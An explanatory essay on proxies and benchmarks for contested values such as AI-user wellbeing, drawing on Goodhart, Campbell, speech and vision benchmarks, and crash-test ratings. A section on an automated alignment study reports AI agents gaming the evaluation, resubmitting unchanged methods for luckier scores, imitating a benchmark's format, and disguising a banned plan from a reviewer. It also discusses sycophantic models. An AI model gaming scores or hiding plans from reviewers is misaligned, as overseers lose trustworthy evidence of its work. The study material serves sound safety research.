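# Whether measurable proxies can improve AI systems on contested values

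## Proxies, benchmarks and contested values

Developers improve AI systems largely by scoring them. They change a model, run it on a set of test cases, and keep the change if the score goes up. This works best where a right answer exists, as in arithmetic or in code that either runs or fails. But developers also want their systems to be good for users, to treat people fairly, and to leave people in charge of their own lives. There is no agreed definition of these aims and no direct way to measure them, so any score for them has to be a proxy.

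A user tells a chatbot that she and her boyfriend of four years argue most weeks, and asks whether she should leave him. The developer has replies from two versions of the model and wants to know which served her better. One sympathises with her and tells her to leave. The other gives no verdict and asks what the arguments are about, what she would miss, and whom else she has talked to. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) addresses almost exactly this case. It says that when a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help the user think the matter through rather than give an answer. This policy leaves open how the developer would find out whether the next version follows it, and whether users are better off when it does.

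The developer here wants to know about the user's wellbeing. Psychologists call a quality that can't be observed directly, such as wellbeing or honesty, a *construct*. The developer can observe a thumbs-up, the length of the conversation, or whether the user comes back tomorrow, and any of these becomes a *proxy* when the developer uses it in place of the construct. OpenAI says it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. The choice of proxy matters a good deal, because a user who comes back every night to discuss the same boyfriend counts as a success on return visits but quite possibly isn't getting what they came for.

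Comparing two versions of a model takes more than one conversation, so developers can use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. The rule can be an answer key for sums, but the boyfriend question needs a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, often with weights. An invented rubric might give a reply two points for asking whether she is safe, one for raising a consideration on each side, and minus two for issuing a verdict. OpenAI reports working with over 90 physicians across more than 30 countries to build rubrics for complex conversations. People can apply a rubric by hand, but for thousands of replies a developer may prefer an *LLM judge*, a second large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) that scores each reply against the rubric. The minus two in the invented rubric reflects an opinion about how people ought to make decisions, and someone who sees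 only the final score can't tell that the opinion affected it.

### Hard to measure, or hard to agree on

A score might be difficult to produce because there is too little data or because people disagree about values, and these two reasons are often confused. Suppose that one make of lift kills one person every ten years on average, and a rival make kills one every twenty. Everyone agrees on what a death in a lift accident is. But the first make has about a nine in ten chance of getting through a given year without a death, and the second about nineteen in twenty, so one year's record is little help in telling them apart. Researchers can observe more years or more lifts, or perhaps count near misses, without first settling a question of value.

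Two people who read the user's complete diary for the next five years might agree on every fact in it and still disagree about which reply served her. Wellbeing is a *contested value*, meaning that informed people disagree about what it consists of, or how much each part counts, even when they agree on the facts. Fairness and autonomy are also contested. If one hiring system selects the same share of applicants from each of two groups, and another makes the same number of mistakes about each group, data on more applicants will not show which system is fairer.

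The best-known treatment of such disputes is a work of philosophy, Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). It points out that two people who disagree over whether a picture is a work of art may not agree about what the words mean, as they would if they disagreed over whether it was painted in oils or tempera. Gallie held that disputes over the proper use of some concepts, among them art, democracy and social justice, never end but are still genuine, because respectable arguments and evidence sustain them even though no argument can resolve them. Such a concept gives credit for a valued achievement with several parts, which people can rank differently without absurdity. New circumstances can unpredictably change what the achievement amounts to, and each side knows that others contest its usage. Democracy, for example, may mean above all the power to remove a government, equal access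 to office, or continuous participation by citizens, and a country can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Gallie illustrated this with an imaginary bowling championship that has no points and no judges. One team concentrates entirely on speed, another on direction, and each team's supporters insist that theirs is playing the game best. Gallie thought quantitative scoring would be difficult, if not impossible, in such a contest, because no general principle could decide whether one team had done better at speed than the other had at direction. A wellbeing benchmark applies quantitative scoring to a similar kind of contest.

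Gallie did not use wellbeing as an example, but he raised an objection that applies to it, which is that people who seem to be contesting one concept may simply be confusing two. Perhaps "wellbeing" refers to two different things, feeling good and living well, and each could have its own score. Gallie replied that rival users of a genuinely contested concept all look back to a common exemplar, as democrats of many kinds look back to the French Revolution. Wellbeing has no obvious exemplar, so the objection has some force. But having two scores doesn't help the developer much, because she still has to decide which reply to train the model towards.

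### Three accounts of wellbeing

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families. Hedonists hold that pleasure and the absence of suffering are what make a life go well. The usual measure is the affect report, in which people say how happy, calm or anxious they feel now or felt over the past day. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person's desires come true, whatever she feels. Researchers who lean this way tend to use life-satisfaction scales, on which people judge their lives as a whole. These scales match the theory only loosely, because a desire can come true without the person knowing.

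Objective-list theories, the remaining family, hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and running one's own life, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Multi-domain flourishing scales, which have separate questions for separate areas of life, come closest to this view. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay on bringing the science of wellbeing into AI development, cites the psychologist Martin Seligman's PERMA framework, whose five parts are positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. The match is again imperfect, because these scales rely mostly on self-reports, and an objective good is supposed to count whatever people report.

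The choice between the accounts would matter even if the developer knew everything that would follow from each reply. Suppose that if the chatbot tells the user to leave her partner, she does so within the week. She is relieved, has few bad days that year, and gets into the habit of taking her decisions to the chatbot. If it asks her questions instead, she spends two miserable months thinking it over and leaves him anyway. By then she has a firmer sense of what she wants, and she has revived two old friendships while talking it through.

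A hedonist who adds up the days of that year prefers the first reply. Someone with autonomy and friendship on her list of goods will probably prefer the second. The desire theorist has to ask which desire counts. The user wanted to be told what to do, and the first reply told her; if she also wants, on reflection, to run her own life, the second did more for a desire that may matter more to her. Affect reports through the year would favour the first reply and a flourishing scale could well favour the second, without an error of measurement in either. (Stretch the year to twenty and the hedonist may change her mind as well, so the time span is one more thing to choose.)

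One response is to ask about everything. amandango's *AI Wellbeing Dashboard* proposes that users rate each interaction with an AI application and that a public dashboard rank the applications. The questions, drawn from several theories, cover how the interaction made the user feel, whether it left her more able to make her own choices, what she was trying to achieve and how far she achieved it. On the evening itself, the verdict would probably do better on feelings and goals, and the questions better on choice. amandango proposes several metrics because nobody knows which theory is correct and one metric may catch what another misses. That is a good reason to collect them all, but a single ranking requires weighting them, and people who disagree about the theories will disagree about the weights.

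The Gradient essay treats the lack of a theory as less of a problem. It argues that people have flourished without a settled definition of flourishing, and that they agree on many of the ingredients, such as supportive relationships, meaningful work and positive emotions. This seems right in many cases. A reply that mocked the user and gave her false information about her legal rights would be worse on every account of flourishing, and a benchmark could penalize it without favoring any of them. But agreement on the ingredients doesn't settle which reply is better when each supplies more of one ingredient and less of another, as the two replies to the boyfriend question do.

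The same essay points out that wellbeing is also hard to measure, a problem that agreeing on hedonism would not solve. Time on a site is easy to record, but the felt meaning of a life or the quality of a friendship is hard to record, especially from within one app. The effect of any small intervention is also difficult to isolate because so much else happens in a user's life.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

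Even proxies that everyone accepts can have a further problem, which economists encountered in monetary policy. In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing credit. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes the experience that followed as troublesome and at times unhappy. The Bank of England had equations that linked the amount of money people held to incomes, prices and interest rates. *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, by the historian Needham (2011), recounts that in 1972 the Bank judged that such equations fit the past well enough to be a useful guide to policy. By April 1973 the Bank conceded that the old relationships no longer held.

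Other central banks had similar trouble. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of how the phrase arose, explains that each country tended to target the measure of money with the steadiest link to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these links had broken, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The account describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, and notes that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have disturbed the figures anyway.

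A regularity may be real even if it breaks down when a policy tries to exploit it. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings, whose sales predict weddings a couple of months later and, more loosely, births after that. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings. The link between sales and weddings depended on couples having no reason to do without a ring.

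Most people know Goodhart's law in the wording that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is broader than the original and states as a rule what the original described as a tendency. It also leaves out the original context, in which the Bank of England could see its equations fail because statisticians measured money, incomes and prices separately. This matters for AI because a developer who trains a model to score well on a wellbeing rubric has no separate measure of wellbeing that would show a similar failure.

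*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists familiar ways an AI score can lose its link to what it is meant to measure: training on data that includes the test questions, reporting results selectively, and tuning a model towards what its raters like. A model tuned too far towards approval can become sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users or flatters them even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms the users' interests. OpenAI says that in 2025 it rolled back an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and that it changed how it uses feedback.

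Donald T. Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s while studying how governments evaluate social programmes. In what is now called Campbell's law, he argued that the more officials rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people will be under to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Under pressure to raise it, some officers failed to record complaints. Burglars could also earn lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some they had not committed, so the pressure distorted sentencing as well as the statistics.

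In another case, a school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to particular test questions. They argued that the agreed goal had been to improve scores on that test. In effect, they denied that the test was a proxy for anything else. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also did not want to abolish tests, which he thought could be valuable indicators where teachers were aiming at general competence.

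### Necessary, sufficient, harmful

The dispute over wellbeing scores for AI involves three questions, and evidence on one may not settle the others. One is whether progress requires a measure. amandango thinks it does, writing "We get what we measure" and arguing that companies will keep optimising for profit and engagement until someone measures wellbeing and rewards it. On the other side, OpenAI presented its new behaviour on break-up questions as a decision about how ChatGPT ought to act and cited no score in support. The company says it holds itself to a single test, which is not numerical: whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support.

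A measure can be necessary without being sufficient. A wellbeing score could rise for years while users fared no better, either because developers had found ways to raise it that helped no one or because it had tracked the wrong thing from the start. A score that fails to help people does not necessarily harm them. Pursuing it does harm when it leaves them worse off than if nobody had kept score, as when the Texarkana pupils were taught test answers in place of lessons. Pursuing a chatbot's score could likewise harm the user with the boyfriend, even if the measure were necessary.

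## How a shared benchmark produces progress, and whether AI safety needs one

People who say that AI safety needs a measure usually have in mind the precedent of speech recognition, machine translation and computer vision, where researchers have competed on shared benchmarks since the late 1980s and systems have improved enormously. The linguist Mark Liberman calls this approach the common task method, or common task framework. *Pre-read*, a course note on benchmarks, repeats the statistician David Donoho's remark that statistical training neglects this idea more than any other from machine learning.

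An organiser publicly describes a task, such as turning recorded speech into text. The organiser releases training data, in this case thousands of recordings with correct transcripts, and keeps back another batch as a hidden test set. Competing teams build their systems however they like. Each system then transcribes the hidden recordings, a program counts the words the system got wrong, and the organiser publishes a ranking of the teams by error rate. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writes that machine learning depends on this one trick of splitting the data in two.

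Shared data make comparison cheap. If two teams each record their own speakers and each report 90% of words correct, nobody can tell whether one has the better system or the clearer speakers. The automatic score gives quick feedback, because a team can try an idea in the morning and drop it by lunch without convening a panel of listeners. (For this it scores itself on a slice of the training data that it has set aside.)

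The hidden test set guards against researchers overestimating their own systems. A system can memorise its training recordings and fail on anything new, and a researcher who tries fifty variants and keeps the best one has chosen it partly because it got lucky. The ranking also helps researchers' careers, since an unknown student whose system comes first has a publishable result and doesn't need a famous supervisor to vouch for it.

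### From speech recognition to ImageNet

The method grew out of a loss of trust in research on machine translation and speech recognition. John Pierce, a vice president at Bell Labs, helped write the 1966 ALPAC report, which criticised machine translation research, and three years later he attacked speech recognition in *Whither Speech Recognition*. He complained that people built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything definite from them. According to Liberman, these criticisms left both fields without American research funding from 1975 to 1986.

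Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, restarted the funding by insisting on evaluation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a neutral body, ran the tests on shared datasets. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) argues that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. In one task, Resource Management, users asked a naval database questions such as "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" (Jelinek, 2009, *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*). A sponsor who knew nothing about acoustics could see whether a system had got the words right, and whether it got more right than last year.

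Some researchers complained that regular testing put them back in first grade. But researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon scoring themselves every hour, making small changes and keeping whatever raised the score, which is known as hill climbing. Some groups joined without DARPA money because they valued taking part. Liberman's account is convincing about money and habits, but less conclusive about how much of the later improvement came from the method, because computers also became much faster over those decades and no second community of speech researchers worked without the tests.

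Computer vision followed a similar path. *Benchmarks*, a textbook chapter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, traces it from MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits published in 1998, to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of things like cars and dogs, and then to ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Researchers moved to a harder dataset when systems began to do well on the old one. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks are now the dominant way to evaluate machine learning models, and researchers need to beat the best existing score to justify a new algorithm. The same work describes the Nobel Prize that John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared in 2024, for predicting protein structures, as the first awarded for benchmark-driven research.

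### Ten years on the same test images

A test set is no longer well hidden once thousands of papers have used it. Researchers have seen which changes raised the score and copied them, so the leading systems might owe their position to quirks of the test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They drew images from the original sources, limited the ImageNet search to images uploaded in a similar period, and gave labellers the original instructions. Then they ran a wide range of published models, spanning a decade, on the old and new images.

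Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss amounted to about five years of progress. Yet the order of the models hardly changed. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and slipped from first place to third, just behind models it had barely led. AlexNet, the 2012 network that turned the field towards deep learning, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed 64th. A straight line fits the ImageNet results well:

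new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

A model that scored 70% on the old images should score about 57.5% on the new ones, and one that scored 80% should score about 68.6%. So a ten-point lead on the old images became about eleven points on the new ones. If later models had been overfitted to the old images, their lead should have shrunk.

Recht and colleagues considered three possible sources of the fall in accuracy. Chance in drawing the sample could explain about one point either way, because the new ImageNet set had 10,000 images. Overfitting to the old test set would have hurt the most heavily tuned models most, but those models did not show the largest drops. The remaining explanation was a difference in the images themselves. They could recover almost the original accuracies by choosing only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, so small decisions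 about which images to keep had moved the scores by more than ten points.

This result supports using a benchmark to compare two models, but weakens the case for using it to measure how good either one is. A claim such as "this model gives safe advice 90% of the time" is a measurement of one model, and it depends heavily on which cases went into the test. Recht and colleagues also followed the original procedure for building the test set as closely as they could. The surviving ranking is therefore evidence that researchers hadn't overfitted to the original test images, but it is little evidence of whether the procedure tested the right thing.

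Hardt's research group treats disagreement between labellers as noise. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports the group's result that, when labellers are unreliable, a benchmark should collect only one label per item, because extra labels are more useful on new items. This makes sense when labellers disagree because some of them have misidentified a dog in a photograph. But when they are judging whether a chatbot should have told someone to leave her boyfriend, collecting one label per reply would hide their disagreement.

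### The case for safety benchmarks

Advocates of safety benchmarks want to give safety research shared tests, as Wayne did for speech research. Without them, they argue, researchers can't tell which work is succeeding, and a young researcher has little reason to choose a safety problem over one with a well-known leaderboard. Countries can also share a benchmark more easily than a policy, so Chinese and American laboratories could compete on honesty without first agreeing on regulation. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has run a prize competition called SafeBench to encourage people to build such tests.

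A shared benchmark would also help auditors. Without a number to check, they have to rely on discretion, which an incompetent or captured auditor will use badly. Companies may not create such a benchmark themselves, since a laboratory has little to gain from publishing a test on which its own models score poorly. But if a respected test existed, the same laboratory would have a reason to compete on it, in what advocates call a race to the top.

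Advocates accept that a bad benchmark could do damage. A crude honesty test, for example, might select models that hide dishonesty well as readily as honest ones. But they argue that a bad public benchmark is still better than none, because outsiders can find fault with it more easily than with a company's private idea of best practice. This argument is plausible where outsiders have some other way to notice the fault, but weaker where the benchmark is the only evidence, as it might be for wellbeing.

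Most of this supports the weak claim that benchmarks speed up progress on safety. CeSIA makes a much stronger claim, that systematic progress on safety is impossible without standardised measurements. It compares AI before benchmarks to bridge-building before standard units, when a builder abroad could not reliably copy a safe design specified in "three royal cubits". The comparison doesn't quite support that claim, because although standard units made good bridges easier to copy, people were building them long before the metre.

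### Progress without a score

The history of speech recognition itself casts doubt on the strong claim. Statistical recognisers relied for decades on the hidden Markov model, which treats the sounds in a recording as clues to an unseen sequence of states. Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* traces that approach to government cryptography research in the 1960s. Jelinek, who led IBM's work on speech, describes a task force there that was already active in 1971, long before Wayne's evaluations. The central idea came from mathematics developed for another purpose, and IBM pursued it without a public leaderboard. IBM did count its own system's errors, so the case shows that progress is possible without a shared benchmark, but not whether it is possible without any measurement.

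Accident investigation can improve safety without a score to measure it. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up over the Mediterranean. British engineers put the fuselage of another Comet in a water tank, pressurised it repeatedly to simulate flights, and found that the metal eventually cracked from fatigue. Designers could use that finding at once. Similarly, OpenAI withdrew an over-agreeable ChatGPT update in 2025 after users complained, without a sycophancy score to alert it to the problem.

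In both cases, though, people could recognise the failure when they saw it. Everyone agrees, for example, that an aircraft should not fall apart. Changes in how an AI system handles a contested value are harder to judge this way. OpenAI's policy on break-up questions may well have been an improvement, but without some kind of measurement it is hard to know whether users are better off. The strong claim seems false for finding improvements but more defensible for confirming them, at least where the benefits are spread thinly over many people.

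The strong claim also assumes that the measure comes before the progress. The philosopher Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), describes a case in which the two developed together. Early investigators couldn't check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, because they would have needed a thermometer they already knew to be accurate. They started from the feeling of hot and cold. Simple instruments that broadly agreed with this feeling then gave people reason to correct it. For example, lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has just been in cold water, even though the instrument's reading of the water hasn't risen.

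Later stages of thermometry followed the same pattern. Jean-André De Luc showed that boiling water was a less reliable fixed point than it had seemed, by removing the dissolved air from water and heating it well past its usual boiling point. The temperature of steam proved steadier. In the 1840s Victor Regnault compared thermometers without relying on a theory of heat, by testing whether instruments of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then gave temperature a theoretical definition, which physicists used to correct the air thermometers. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration.

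The history of the thermometer suggests that a rough measure of wellbeing can be useful before anyone has a finished definition, provided people use it to improve the definition and are willing to replace it. But Regnault's thermometers had two advantages that a wellbeing score lacks. They measured something that did not depend on what anyone valued, and what they measured had not been trained to produce good readings.

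### Ten measured failures and 1,601 attempts

The strongest recent evidence for the weak claim comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Chen and colleagues picked ten kinds of misbehaviour that already had public benchmarks, including sycophancy, deception, social bias, revealing private information, and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). For each one, five AI agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the misbehaviour out of a small open model. Chen began the work in an Anthropic fellowship programme, so the company has an interest in the result.

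The set-up was close to a small common task. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a second model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents shared a forum and a leaderboard, and worked for up to 48 hours. They had the names of three to five benchmarks for the failure they were working on but never saw the test questions, and they were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

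On each benchmark the score was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% had closed half its gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the shares closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. If a method closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 33%, but its geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by excelling on one test and ignoring another. The evaluator also disqualified any method that significantly lowered the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

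Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Results on tests that the agents had not been optimizing for matter more for the weak claim. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents' instructions never mentioned. Chen and colleagues also tested the trained models with Petri, a tool in which one model holds adversarial conversations with another to elicit bad behaviour. The trained models did better on almost every failure at each length of conversation. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

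The study also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method for the same benchmarks. After 6.4 hours on average, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people attempted. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average.

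This was not a fair race, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as one. The people submitted an idea once and never saw how it scored, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. But the unfairness is itself informative about benchmarks. One side could test its ideas cheaply and repeatedly and the other could not, which is the advantage that Wayne's programme gave to speech researchers. (The two sides also differed in being software and people, so the study can't say how much of the gap is due to feedback.)

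Two further runs suggest that testing for a failure in several different ways is safer than relying on one test, though even several tests can miss something. When the agents optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. When Chen and colleagues made agents look for more novel methods to reduce sycophancy, the winning method did at least as well on the target benchmarks but worse under Petri.

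A monitoring model checked the records of all 1,601 attempts and found that agents had cheated in 39. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported for any failure came from these 39 attempts. They add that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might have avoided it.

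In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, the early version had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is weaker evidence than the main experiments, where Petri was a separate check, because the agent was optimising the Petri score that also supplied the headline result, although the setup seems closer to real development.

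The ten failures were also unusually easy to define. Sycophancy, for instance, meant giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth, which assumes that there is a truth. Even these benchmarks may not measure safety, and Chen and colleagues call them only proxies for how models behave in use. They did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. An earlier version of the report, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that fixes were judged by an objective benchmark rather than a fallible human. The later version drops "reliably" and "objective" and limits the title to well-characterised failures.

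*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) explains why that limit matters. Much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks, whose results people find hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research on such tasks could look compelling while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if the agents sabotage nothing. Developers would then be confident in a system they had failed to align. Judging whether a chatbot is good for its users looks much more like one of these fuzzy tasks than like counting how often it gives in on a matter of fact.

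### How a benchmark wears out

Benchmarks can also stop working after a good start. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems checked by human reviewers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that each problem comes from a real issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code to fix the issue, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. Companies soon quoted the score whenever they launched a new model.

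Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped using the benchmark and explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining problems were too hard for the models or were broken. It audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected working code.

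That means about 138 problems were audited and at least 82 were faulty. A model that failed those 82 and solved every other problem in the set would score about 84%. The leading models were already within a few points of that, so the benchmark had little room left to show genuine improvement. Passing a faulty test might even count against a model, because one way to pass is to have seen the expected answer.

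OpenAI found that this had happened too. Some of the problems and their solutions had turned up in the models' training data, which the company compares to giving students the exam paper and the answers beforehand. Recht and colleagues found that a decade of reuse had done ImageNet little damage, but most of the models they tested had learned from a fixed collection of training images. Large language models learn from much of the public internet, and the fixes for these software problems were public before anyone made a benchmark out of them. The benchmark therefore never really had the hidden test set that kept the speech researchers from fooling themselves.

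The auditors could show that a test had rejected a correct answer by running the code and seeing that it worked. If a wellbeing rubric gave a low score to a good reply to the boyfriend question, a reviewer could object, but the rubric's author could simply disagree about what a good reply is. So a faulty rubric might stay in use much longer than a faulty software test.

OpenAI recommends that developers move to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Replacing a benchmark is the usual remedy, but it makes scores from different years hard to compare. Some researchers have instead proposed dynamic benchmarks, in which people keep adding cases that the current best model gets wrong, so the test gets harder as models improve. Hardt's group proved that progress can stall after a few rounds in a formal version of this idea.

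## What public scores did in road safety, hospitals, schools and health budgets

Crash testers have also had to keep replacing their tests. But they have an advantage over builders of software benchmarks: police record road deaths whether or not anyone rates cars, so researchers can check whether better ratings go with fewer deaths. Heart surgery, emergency care and schooling also have records separate from the scores, though their quality varies. These fields therefore offer evidence on how organisations respond to being scored and whether the people they serve end up better off.

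### Crash-test ratings

In 1979 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, began crashing new cars into a barrier and publishing the results for buyers. Its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) ran the frontal test at 35 mph, 5 mph faster than the legally required test. Sensors in a dummy recorded the forces on the head, chest and thighs. A car that did badly could still be sold, so the programme relied on carmakers wanting good results to show customers.

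Congress later asked whether the results predicted real deaths. Comparing the death rates of different models would not have answered this, because sporty cars that appeal to young men have many fatal crashes however well built they are. Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, avoided this problem by studying only cars that had hit each other head-on, so that both drivers were in the same crash however recklessly one had been driving. He found 396 fatal collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts and NCAP had tested both models or nearly identical ones.

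In 125 of these collisions, one car's dummy had recorded more than 56 g in the chest (56 times the acceleration of gravity) and the other's had recorded 56 g or less. From the weights of the cars and the age and sex of the drivers, Kahane expected 68.2 deaths in the worse-scoring cars and 77.6 in the better-scoring ones. In fact 80 and 74 drivers died. The relative risk in the better-scoring cars was therefore

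(74 ÷ 80) ÷ (77.6 ÷ 68.2) = 0.81

or 19% lower. With a composite of all three body regions, the reduction was 20 to 25%.

The force on the dummy's thighs also distinguished safer cars from less safe ones about as well as chest force did, even though leg injuries on their own seldom kill anyone. Kahane did not fully understand why, but he pointed out that well-designed cars tend to do well on every reading, which would make thigh force a proxy for good design in general. A maker that only softened the dashboard at knee height would probably improve the reading but save very few lives, so the correlation is useful only while makers are not doing this.

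NCAP scores improved most in 1983 to 1986 models. Between the 1979 and 1991 models, belted drivers' risk of dying in a head-on collision fell by 20 to 25%, with the largest falls just after 1982. Kahane declined to say how much of this reduction NCAP had caused.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American car insurers, runs its own crash tests. In its side test, introduced in 2003, it drove a 1,500 kg barrier shaped like the front of an SUV into the driver's side of cars at 31 mph. Only 17% of the vehicles it tested in the first year earned the top rating, "good", but every vehicle it tested in 2010 did. Teoh and Lund, in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, counted 347 driver deaths per 100,000 left-side crashes in vehicles rated poor for driver protection, and 92 in those rated good. After they adjusted for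 the drivers and for vehicle type and weight, the risk was 70% lower in vehicles rated good. They compared only models with standard side airbags, so this benefit is additional to that of having airbags. Teoh and Lund worked for IIHS and were evaluating their employer's test, though the data on deaths came from a federal census. They also note that makers had promised to fit side airbags for other reasons and that a federal rule was on its way, so the test doesn't explain all of the improvement in ratings.

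Crash-test ratings predict deaths better when the crash closely resembles the test. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) estimated that a driver's odds of dying in a head-on crash were about 74% lower in a vehicle rated good on an older IIHS frontal test than in one rated poor, with a wide margin of error (28% to 91%). For crashes in general between two similar vehicles, the estimated reduction was 34% and not statistically significant. Harless and Hoffer, in *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk?*, found the same pattern in earlier research, where studies of crashes very like the test supported the ratings and studies of other crashes gave weak or inconsistent support. VCU News (2007) reported that in their own results, ratings generally matched death rates for passenger cars but not for trucks.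 *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers* found no link between side ratings and deaths among adults in the back seat, although only 172 of the passengers in that analysis were in rated vehicles.

Europe's programme, Euro NCAP, started in 1996 and awards stars. In *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, Lie and Tingvall (2002) used Swedish police reports to compare the two cars in each crash. Cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than two-star or unrated cars for severe or fatal injuries. The stars made no difference for minor injuries, which concerned Lie and Tingvall because police class many neck injuries as minor even when they cause trouble for years. They also warned that their result did not show that a car designed entirely for the test would do well on the road, and recommended monitoring real crashes for signs of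 such cars.

In 2009, Euro NCAP added a test for rear-end crashes, which often injure necks. In *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues later compared five-star with two-star cars in Sweden and found a 40% lower risk of death and a 42% lower risk of permanent medical impairment in the five-star cars. By then, the stars tracked injuries of every severity. The new test may well have helped, but the study can't separate its effect from other changes in cars over those years.

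### The side nobody tested

By 2012 almost every new car earned a good rating in the IIHS frontal test, in which the barrier meets 40% of the car's width. Drivers were still dying in frontal crashes, so IIHS introduced a harder "small overlap" test. Its barrier meets only 25% of the width, on the driver's side, as when a car's front corner hits a tree. It misses most of the structure that carmakers had built to absorb a frontal impact. At first, about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. Thirteen carmakers then changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating.

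IIHS tested the driver's side because every car on the road has a driver. For *Small overlap gap* (2016), its engineers ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating. The Toyota RAV4 would have rated poor. Its structure caved in 13 inches further on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and its door came open. On the Nissan Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. With the bumper covers off, those two models looked different on each side. Two others that looked symmetrical also caved in much further on the passenger's side, probably because the driver's side had thicker or stronger metal.

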